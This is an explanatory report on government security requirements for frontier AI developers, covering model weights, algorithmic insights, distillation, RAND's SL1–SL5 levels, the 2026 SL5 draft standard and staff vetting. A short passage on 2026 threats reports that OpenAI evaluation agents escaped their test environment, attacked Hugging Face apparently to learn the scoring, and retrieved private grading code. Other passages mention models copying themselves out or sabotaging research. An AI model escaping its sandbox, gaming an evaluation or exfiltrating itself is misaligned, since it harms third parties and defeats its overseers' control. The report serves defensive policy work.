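# Government security requirements for frontier AI developers: the protections and who would enforce them

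## What needs protecting, and why governments are involved

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Government security requirements would require these companies to protect their models, and the research behind them, from theft, sabotage and misuse. The US government already sets security rules for nuclear plants, the electricity grid and medical records. Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves how much security to buy, and governments have to decide whether to let that continue.

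*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, applies the term "frontier" to developers whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones available at the time and pose elevated risks if someone steals, misuses or compromises them. This standard rises as the technology advances, so a company that stops improving its models can fall below it.

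### Weights and algorithmic insights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts these numbers until the model performs well, and running the model means using them to do arithmetic on what the user types. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member. Smuggling out a file that large would be difficult but possible.

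Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. The thief still needs chips to run the model but can alter it freely, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The developer can close a customer's account, but it has no control over a stolen copy on someone else's machines. RAND's 2024 report on model weights called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they condense everything it has spent on data, algorithms and computing power. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that companies hold internal models well ahead of anything they have released, and that dangerous abilities in hacking or bioweapon design appear in those models first.

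The other main asset is algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and know-how that let a developer build a better model, or the same model for less. Toner calls them algorithmic secrets. They include the design of the model, the sequence of training steps and ideas that nobody has tried yet. An insight may fit in a sentence or two, so an employee can reveal one by accident in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how this makes insights harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few locked-down servers, but its insights are in code on researchers' laptops, in chat messages and documents, and in the heads of people who go to conferences and change jobs.

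Their value is easier to put a number on than one might expect. Between 2012 and 2023, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years at that rate means three halvings, so a developer with the newer methods needs an eighth of the computing power of one without them. That figure covers the progress of the whole field, published methods included, and a thief would gain only the part he did not already know. He would also need his own data, chips and competent staff. In exchange he gets something that stolen weights mostly do not give him, which is help in building the next model and the one after that. (Mostly, because an expert who studies stolen weights can work out some of the methods behind them.)

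*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, had already identified these two assets. It called for protecting the insights first, "starting yesterday", and expected the weights to matter most as models neared human-level ability. Toner adds training data and chip designs to the list. A thief could make only limited use of chip designs without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC owns nearly all of those.

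### Distillation and sabotage

Distillation differs from theft, though it is often called that. A developer puts questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The practice is ordinary. Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones, academics distil for research, and Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done some distilling of OpenAI's models. It becomes a problem when a competitor does it on a large scale and against the provider's terms. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

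A distiller never touches the weights and sees only what any paying customer could see. For that reason, Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that "model theft" is the wrong name for distillation and that trade-secret law fits it badly. The clearest wrong, on this account, is fraudulent access, such as when a user the provider has cut off returns under a false identity. The distinction between distillation and weight theft matters for security rules because the defences against them barely overlap. Securing the servers that hold the weights does nothing to stop someone from buying the model's answers. To catch a distiller, a developer has to check who its customers are and watch for odd patterns of use, and it will wrongly flag some honest customers.

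Distillation also raises a safety concern. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the large developers' industry body, warns that a distilled model may pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards.

A saboteur, unlike a thief, wants to change something inside the company, for example by tampering with a model during training to weaken it or give it a hidden fault. Measures that stop data from leaving will not necessarily catch such changes, and the developer may go on to sell the damaged model to all its customers. There is little public work on sabotage. CSET lists sabotage of US AI development among the "under-discussed areas" and suggests that defence research agencies start by working out how it might happen.

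### The attackers

The least capable attackers are opportunistic criminals after money, but they can still do damage, usually at the weakest point in the supply chain. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading US developers. Toner judges that much of the data could help train advanced models.

Insiders need less technical skill because they start with legitimate access. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips, while secretly building a business in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026, in the first conviction on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that attacks through people were highly feasible for every class of attacker, even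 the weakest.

State intelligence services are the most capable attackers, able to combine hacking with recruited staff and to spend years on an operation. An insider may be working for one of them. RAND's 2024 report found 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each would be for attackers of different abilities, according to a summary in *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to attackers of increasing ability. CSET expects that even developing the option to keep some weights safe from a capable state could take years, because a model in commercial use has to answer huge numbers of strangers while its weights stay secure.

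In 2026 the developers' own models joined the list of threats. AI agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, running commands and using other software. In July, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI says that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. California has since sued the company. The agents were already inside OpenAI's systems, as an employee would be, though none of this was espionage. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, describes a further step, in which a model that a company uses internally tries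 to copy itself out of the company's systems.

### The evidence of foreign targeting

The most detailed official account is about distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects national security computer systems, issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* jointly with the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a hedged claim that the government knew about the campaigns, which is much weaker than a claim that it directed them.

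The agencies go further and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". In a joint report in November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Toner, however, had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. Sokhansanj noted in July that DeepSeek's models were among China's best even though the company accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges Anthropic had counted, compared with 13 million for MiniMax.

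The advisory weakens that last point, because it reports that DeepSeek drew on a dozen models from four American companies, and Anthropic could see only its own share. But it doesn't settle the dispute. The agencies infer that distillation is important from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That evidence shows that the Chinese companies think distillation is worth the money, but it doesn't show how good their models would be without it. Some of the dates are also puzzling. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out.

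China rejects the charge. When the White House made a similar accusation in an April 2026 memo, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who made the accusation, questioned how much distillers gain, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

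The public evidence on espionage itself is mostly expert judgement. Several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be "looking at frontier model companies". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no specific theft from a lab among the witnesses' examples. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, later gave the same committee a fuller argument. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* sorts the danger to labs into hacking, compromised insiders and distillation. It opens with a hypothetical war over Taiwan in which China uses a frontier model stolen from an American lab, but the real cases it cites are Ding and the distillation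 campaigns.

On 8 December 2026, the NSA said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" AI companies' technology and people. This is the most direct official statement so far, and it comes from the agency best placed to make it. But *NSA backs AI firms in cryptography research row* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, does not identify a country, company or incident. It also suggests that the NSA was responding to press reports that it planned sweeping limits on cryptography research, which would have given the agency a reason to stress the threat.

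The documented thefts are modest: Ding's files, the Mercor data, and a 2023 breach in which an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. Neither the July witnesses, as reported, nor the NSA in December described a foreign intelligence service stealing a frontier model's weights. This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a competent service would try to leave no trace and a company that found one might keep quiet. The case for strict rules to protect against theft by states still rests largely on what their intelligence services could do and would want, and on official statements whose basis the public cannot check.

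### The case for and against intervention

The economic argument for government intervention is that a developer pays the full cost of its own security but may bear only part of the harm from a theft. If someone steals its best model, the developer loses sales and part of its lead, but much of the harm may fall on the victims of attacks carried out with the model or on a country whose rival has just caught up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a security programme costs $300 million and cuts the chance of a theft by ten percentage points. If the theft would cost the company $2 billion, the programme is worth $200 million to the company, and a board considering only the company's finances will reject it. If the same theft would cost everyone else another $8 billion, the programme is worth $1 billion to society. Without intervention, the company therefore underinvests in security even if no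 one there is careless.

Competition makes this worse because strict security slows research, and a company that accepts the delay while its rivals don't will fall behind. Mitch and colleagues conclude that developers may have a reason not to invest in security if they believe their peers are holding back, and they cite former employees of frontier labs who described a lax approach to safety and security. A rule that binds every developer in a country removes this disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones.

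Only a government can supply some of what developers need. Feith argues that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of a hostile state. Security agencies can tell a developer who is targeting it and help to vet its staff. This is a reason for governments to help developers, but agencies can do that without imposing any rules.

Frontier developers already have strong reasons to protect what they own, and the money and technical skill to do it, which is an argument against government intervention. Several have published frameworks that promise more security as their models become more capable. But these are not binding, and Mitch and colleagues found that they differ in how they measure a model's abilities, in the point at which stronger security starts and in the controls that follow. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet, though fierce competitors,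 announced that they would share information on Chinese industrial espionage through the Frontier Model Forum. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, welcomed the plan but thought it would need more explicit government oversight to work.

A more serious objection is that the rules could themselves do harm. Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, so strict standards may entrench incumbents. They may also slow large developers and give an advantage to foreign competitors under looser rules, which would work against the aim of protecting a national lead. Sokhansanj raises a similar concern about incumbents in the distillation debate, arguing that new property rights in a model's answers would mostly benefit the companies that sell those answers.

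How these weigh against each other depends on the attacker. Self-interest probably motivates a developer to put in place most of the protection it needs against ordinary criminals, since it would bear most of the loss itself. Self-interest fails against states, because those defences cost the most and the harm from a theft falls mainly on other people. The size of that harm is unknown. Mitch and colleagues concede that, unlike for nuclear plants, there is little precedent to show how a security lapse at a private lab could badly hurt society. They think that people who expect catastrophic risks from frontier AI will find strict government rules justified, while others may prefer an industry scheme or voluntary partnerships.

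### The parts of a compliance regime

To see what rules would involve, Mitch and colleagues studied US security regimes in other industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found four elements in each regime. The first is a body in charge, which may be a government agency or an industry group, with the authority, money and expertise to run the regime. The second is a set of security requirements, which state what a company must protect and how well. The third is verification that companies meet those requirements, through audits, inspections or compulsory reports. The fourth is enforcement, meaning consequences for failure such as a fine or the loss of permission to sell to the government.

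The regimes got less compliance and left more gaps in security when one element was weak. For example, a strict duty on an AI developer to protect its weights from foreign states would achieve little if inspectors could not tell whether the developer's defences would stop those states.

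## The technical protections at each security level

A rule requiring a developer to protect its model weights has to specify which attackers the weights must be protected from. Defences that would stop a lone criminal would barely slow an intelligence service, and defences against an intelligence service are too expensive to use for every model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore ties each of its five security levels to a type of attacker. Later work, including a 2026 draft standard for the top level, builds on that scale.

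### Attackers and attack vectors

RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Budgets range from $1,000 for an amateur to $1 billion for the few operations that matter most to the most capable states. The third class includes both criminal gangs and the developer's own employees because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

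The table shows the attacker for each level and the main measures that the level adds to those of the levels below it. The attacker definitions are the ones that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker | Rough means | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security tests |
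| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights, two-person approval |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Physical separation, encryption in use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks or sealed weight devices, very few trusted suppliers |

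A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attacker its level is meant to address, but at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim that the system stops most of the operations that level is meant to address.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, to work out what each class could do. It lists 38 ways to attack model weights, or attack vectors, in nine categories, ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if the researchers found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

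The experts then scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector against an average technology company. A score of 1 meant a chance of up to 20 percent, and a score of 5 meant more than 80 percent. Getting a spy hired, for example, scored 1 for the three weaker classes, 3 for a leading state service and 5 for a top-priority state operation. Bribery scored 4 even for the strongest of those three weaker classes. Each defence went into the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 on the vector it counters, and further rounds of consultation adjusted these placements. Eight vectors scored 1 for all three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

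These scores are informed opinion, and they are least reliable for state attackers, which matter most for government policy. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and they agreed much more about criminals than about states. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list based mainly on publicly known cases therefore probably understates what states can do.

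### From SL1 to SL3

SL1 is ordinary corporate security. Staff log in with a password and a second check, the company records who opens the weights, and it installs software updates within about two weeks. A small firm gets much of this by renting servers from a large cloud provider.

At SL2, the weights may exist only on servers, never on a laptop, and a separate system guards the keys that decrypt them. Outside specialists test the defences, and qualified staff are on call day and night. RAND describes this level as mostly applying known good practice everywhere. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which are among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

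SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already have a staff account, so it changes how people work. The developer keeps the weights in a few central places and lets nobody read them directly, since anyone who can read a file can copy it. Researchers instead work with the weights in three ways. The first is through a narrow interface certified by the security team, which might accept text and return only the model's answer. The second lets researchers run any code on the server but allows very little data back out. The third is a room with no outside connection, where engineers can handle the weights freely but cannot bring in or take out electronic devices.

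The benchmark also limits the number of people with such access. At most 100 may run arbitrary code under an output limit, 50 may work in the isolated room and 20 may make copies. RAND's experts disagreed about these numbers. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the total fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces ease the conflict by letting researchers do their work without direct access to the weights.

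At SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and any supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. SL3 also introduces independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The higher levels require more layers because a capable state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and one of them could remove a whole layer.

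### SL4 and SL5

From SL4 upwards, RAND no longer relies on software at the most important points. A program that blocks large transfers is of little use once an intruder controls the computer it runs on, while a cable or chip that physically cannot carry more data is much harder to bypass. Weights at SL4 therefore sit in a physically separate installation, and hardware limits everything that flows out of it. Changes to the code that controls access wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several staff accounts cannot propose and approve one overnight.

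Encryption normally protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to do arithmetic with them, which leaves them exposed. Confidential computing removes most of this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the chip, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answer. Even an administrator with full control of the surrounding computer should not be able to read the weights. Experts who disagreed about much else agreed that this was valuable, though in 2024 the technology was not ready for full commercial use on AI chips and did not protect against attacks on the chip itself.

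The supply-chain rules also tighten. SL4 allows only approved programs on devices with access and calls for an audit of the code built into hardware. RAND expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict review because it depends on so many other packages. A developer would therefore have to secure those packages or write its own. At SL5, software and hardware come from the developer itself or from a very short list of exceptionally reliable sources.

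Developers can store weights in two ways under SL5. The first is on a network with no connection to the outside world, under armed guard, where nobody works alone. The second is in a sealed device modelled on the hardware security modules that hold the most valuable cryptographic keys. These modules perform calculations with a key without revealing it, and an AI version would run the model without releasing the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than the other approaches it described, but knew of no working example. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

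### An example of limiting outbound data

Frontier models are so large that developers can slow their theft by limiting the speed of outgoing connections, even if nobody notices the theft. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, or weights, each stored in one byte, which makes a one-terabyte file. At 1 megabyte a second, a full copy takes about 11.6 days. At 10 kilobytes a second, it takes about 3.2 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete.

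RAND proposes several such limits. At its example SL3 limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing this model would take about 285 years. At SL4, the data leaving through all connections each year should total less than about 5 percent of the weights' size, so a full copy would take about 20 years to leave, whatever the model's size. For an isolated SL5 network, the limit is 50 gigabytes a month regardless of model size. That is surprisingly high for a one-terabyte model, since a full copy could leave in 20 months. But the SL4 limit still applies to network connections, and several people have to approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

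A theft could take less time than this calculation suggests. A thief can halve the transfer time by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, and the model will still work well. Many models also consist of partly separate components, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the file. At 10 kilobytes a second, that reduces the 3.2 years to about 116 days. If much smaller models become dangerous, the method may stop working altogether.

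A limit on a cable also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the higher levels ban personal devices near the weights and add guards and inspections. The limit does little to protect algorithmic insights, because a 2,000-character description of a new training method would pass through the 10-kilobyte-per-second connection in a fifth of a second.

It is harder to determine how much legitimate use the same limit would allow. A word fragment takes up roughly four bytes of text, so 10 kilobytes a second is about 2,500 fragments a second. That is enough for 50 simultaneous conversations at 50 fragments a second each, far too few for a company with millions of customers. The company could run many servers with a limit on each, but an attacker who controlled all of them could take a different part of the model from each one. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about output limits.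 Some thought they were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful. The answer probably depends on how the model is used. A limit that would make a public chatbot unworkable may be tolerable for a model that only a few hundred researchers use.

### The 2026 standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts from that internal use. Its main case is a lab close to automating AI research, where a model is worth more for the research it does inside the company than for what customers pay. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's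 deputy chief information security officer, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to move to it now. A company can rewrite its password rules in a week, but it cannot quickly put up a shielded building or add a security feature to an existing chip. Chip designers fix such features before manufacturing starts, and the features take years to develop, so a lab that wants them in 2028 has to talk to its suppliers well before then. The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, therefore concentrates on facilities, hardware and the capabilities an organisation needs years to build.

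The SL5 requirements take the form of an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many high-security organisations already follow. A control is a single requirement, and the catalogue often leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires two authorised people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which actions. The overlay directs labs to apply this control especially to operations on their most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. It also requires at least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights to be a custodian with the highest internal clearance. An organisation that already uses the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add.

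The draft covers 43 controls in 10 families, including 11 controls on protecting systems and communications and 9 on the supply chain. It is a partial overlay, since a full SL5 standard would also include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. Several of the supply-chain entries do little more than refer to existing federal guidance.

The design centres on a network with no internet connection, which may link several buildings. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, and software can access the protected weights only there. Staff must test and sign all software before it runs in an enclave. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is the last line of defence, though Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the exact figure. To make the limit easier to meet, they suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what other systems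 need, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

The buildings follow rules adapted from those for rooms where US officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. They have windows only where safety codes require them, contain no wireless devices, and are shielded against leaks of the faint radio signals that computers give off. Traffic between buildings goes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

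Existing chips do not meet SL5, which requires the AI chip to protect itself even when an attacker controls the host computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host's processor. Makers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to withstand.

Two other problems may need research as well as money. Training data from outside could carry hidden attacks on the model. The draft requires labs to screen all of it in isolation, but the authors concede that no known method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker's work. Training across several sites may become impractical, because any transfer too big for the enclave's bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted disks. The authors invite evidence that secure long-distance links could work instead. They also count a model that tries to copy itself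 out or sabotage research as an insider threat, but leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

### Why insights are harder to contain

Nearly all of these protections depend on knowing where the weights are. Algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, so securing the code is not enough to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so its value does not show where protections should go. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, was among the most valuable ideas in the field, yet it was compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

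Twenty experts took part in a workshop in May 2025 to extend the 2024 scale to insights, half of them remotely and in their own time. The attackers stayed the same, but the list of attack vectors grew to 44, including six specific to insights. The additions include a former employee's knowledge, watching a screen over someone's shoulder, and drawing information out of a person in conversation. Such methods may be enough to steal an insight, but are at most one step in a longer operation to steal weights.

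The five insight levels correspond to the same five attackers and add to the protections for weights. A developer can choose its weight and insight levels separately. For example, it could keep its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

The main tool is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people, or none, hold all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 formalises this with named compartments, membership lists, document labels and software that monitors what moves between compartments. Level 4 enforces the boundaries through encryption and the computer's operating system, so that even an administrator in one compartment cannot open another's files. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive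 compartments, and each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels. The top levels also tightly limit researchers' travel and private communication.

AI tools complicate this because a coding assistant that can search a company's whole codebase may show an engineer material from a compartment he isn't allowed to see. The level 4 benchmark bans AI coding assistants that run outside the developer's own systems. Complying would be harder now than a few years ago because AI writes most of the leading labs' code. A lab would have to run its assistants in-house and restrict what each can access.

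The experts agreed on the basics and on the importance of insider threats, but split over physical measures such as soundproofing and radio shielding. Participants with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. The split may partly reflect what each group has seen, since intelligence officers are more likely to know of secret operations in which such methods worked, but it could equally reflect habit.

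### Where developers stand

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave the clearest outside estimate of the labs' security in her talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025). In May 2025 she judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no lab's level was public. She works with the labs' security teams, so she knows more about their security than most outsiders do, but she also leads a campaign for stronger security. The estimate is now a year and a half old, and the labs' levels may have changed since.

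Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already" have the measures in the lower levels. The gaps in commercial chips suggest that no developer could have fully met the SL5 draft when it appeared in March. The July incident, in which OpenAI's own agents ran commands on its research computers, casts doubt on whether the company meets SL3, the level at which a developer should be able to contain someone already inside. But the incident is weak evidence about the security of the weights, which may have much stronger defences than an evaluation system. The developers' published safety frameworks differ too much to settle which levels they meet.

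### The cost to research

SL1 and SL2 interfere little with researchers' work. SL3 rules out much of the popular software for debugging models or studying how they work inside, because that software needs full access to the weights. At SL4, the security team can veto product decisions, and preventing leaks takes priority over speed. At SL5, the rules apply even when a system has failed and plugging in an outside device would be the quickest repair.

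The ban on interactive coding would be the most noticeable change for a researcher in one of the draft standard's enclaves. Researchers who normally run some code, look at the result and change a line would have to get each version tested and signed before running it. Thiergart and colleagues soften this by letting AI models run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, where unreviewed code is allowed. How much time that would save depends on how many experiments need direct access to the weights.

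Compartmentalisation may be more disruptive than any of the hardware protections. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and strict compartments are meant to stop ideas from moving between teams. Thiergart, who wants SL5, says that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also doubts that engineers would agree to move to remote data centres. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that experts who stressed either the need for strong security or the disruption it causes did not generally dispute the other. They disagreed about whether protecting a given company's insights was worth the disruption.

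None of these sources estimates how much development would slow. That is a serious gap for a government considering a mandate, because a ten percent slowdown might be worth accepting to protect a national lead, while a fifty percent slowdown might lose it.

### Is SL5 worth attempting?

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security, which gives this view some support. Other experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. If either group is right, money spent on SL5 would be wasted.

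The usual reply is that imperfect security can still be worth having. Thiergart argues that the work would at least make attacks far more expensive, and that strong containment would gain time even against a highly capable AI that no system could hold forever. The definitions of the attackers support her argument. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop, at up to $10 million each, but only a handful of the kind that SL5 addresses, at up to $1 billion each. A developer that reaches a solid SL4 therefore forces a hostile state to use one of its few top-priority operations. This seems right to a point, but it is a better argument for SL4 than for SL5, because a state that believed a model could decide a military or economic contest might well use one of those operations against it.

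The criticism that SL5 is only paperwork is harder to dismiss. Under the draft standard, a company's own security chief certifies that its buildings meet the rules, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. RAND never intended its lists as a compliance regime, and warned that a prescriptive framework can distract an organisation from its particular weaknesses. A lab could satisfy all 43 items and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

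Inspectors can test many of the security measures directly. For example, they can measure how much data a connection carries, or check whether an AI chip rejects unsigned code. At SL4, RAND recommends placing software inside the protected installation that continually tries to send data out, and having a team attempt the same by hand. If independent inspectors ran such tests, they would discover whether a developer had complied only on paper. The risk of compliance only on paper is greatest for staff reliability and management priorities, which have no comparable test.

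### Publicly funded security research

Developers also tend to underinvest in security research. Every lab would benefit from a sealed device for model weights, but the first company to develop one would bear the cost and the risk of failure. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose that government partner with the labs to invest public money in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

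More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for the field. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first for importance, confidential computing fourth, public-private partnerships sixth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The top six for cost-effectiveness included no hardware projects. They were cheaper work, such as a shared library of guidance, specifications for expert attack tests and plans for responding to incidents.

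That difference could help to divide the work. Developers and industry groups can afford shared guidance and incident plans, while new hardware is expensive, slow and uncertain, so it is a more natural use of public money. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs and governments, and two of them co-founded it. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of its recommendations, including the partnerships, the auditing protocols and the specifications for attack tests. RAND gave that disclosure to independent reviewers, who checked the paper for bias. The case for the hardware depends less on trusting the authors, since RAND had called for a sealed weight device two years earlier and commercial chips were still inadequate according to the 2026 draft standard.

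## Vetting staff and restricting research

Researchers can leak what they remember even if a developer limits how much data can leave its network. To protect this knowledge, the developer has to decide whom to trust, limit what each person learns, and watch for misuse. Governments can help with these measures or require them. In a few fields, the US government has gone further and claimed the power to keep private researchers' discoveries secret, even when the research is privately funded.

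### Checks, access and monitoring

The harm an employee could do depends on what they can access, so it makes sense to match the depth of a background check to the job. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes three levels for frontier labs. For most staff, a lab would check only immigration status and government lists of restricted people. It would also review the foreign travel, business ties and contacts of staff who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a check based on the one for US security clearances, including a detailed questionnaire, scrutiny of debts and foreign loyalties, and further checks for as long as they hold the job.

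A lab might not want to give everyone the deepest check, because most of the people flagged could be innocent. Suppose a lab with 5,000 staff employs five spies, and the check flags 80 percent of spies and 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 100 innocent people, so only one flagged person in 26 is a spy. If the lab checks only the 200 people who can reach the weights, it will wrongly flag about four. It will also miss any spy among the other 4,800, which is acceptable only if those people really cannot reach the weights.

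Vetting depends on limiting each person's access to what their work requires, which is the principle behind the research compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend. A check at hiring is a poor guide to what someone will do later. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files in 2022. The US government's continuous vetting, which searches criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new risks, might have missed him too, because his secret business in China might not have appeared in any of them. Software that detects unusual copying would have had a better chance of catching him.

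Monitoring staff is harder in an AI lab than in most companies because staff can ask an internal model for sensitive information that no file contains, and an ordinary log of who opened which file would not record this. Just Security recommends that labs record what staff type into internal models and how the models respond. Those records would contain much of a lab's research, so the lab would have to guard them as carefully as its code.

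### What vetting the government offers

The US government offers private firms little help with vetting staff unless they do classified work for it. A defence contractor's staff can obtain security clearances when a contract requires them, and some AI companies, including Google, already handle classified data. Any firm can search the government's public lists of people under trade restrictions, but a competent intelligence service is unlikely to send a recruit whose name is on one.

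Some other industries have had more government help with vetting. Port workers go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks to get a credential from the Transportation Security Administration. A programme that has since ended required chemical plants to screen staff and visitors against a terrorism watchlist, and it identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links. Frontier labs have no equivalent. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one possible form of support. Just Security treats this as a pledge that the agencies have yet to turn into a working service.

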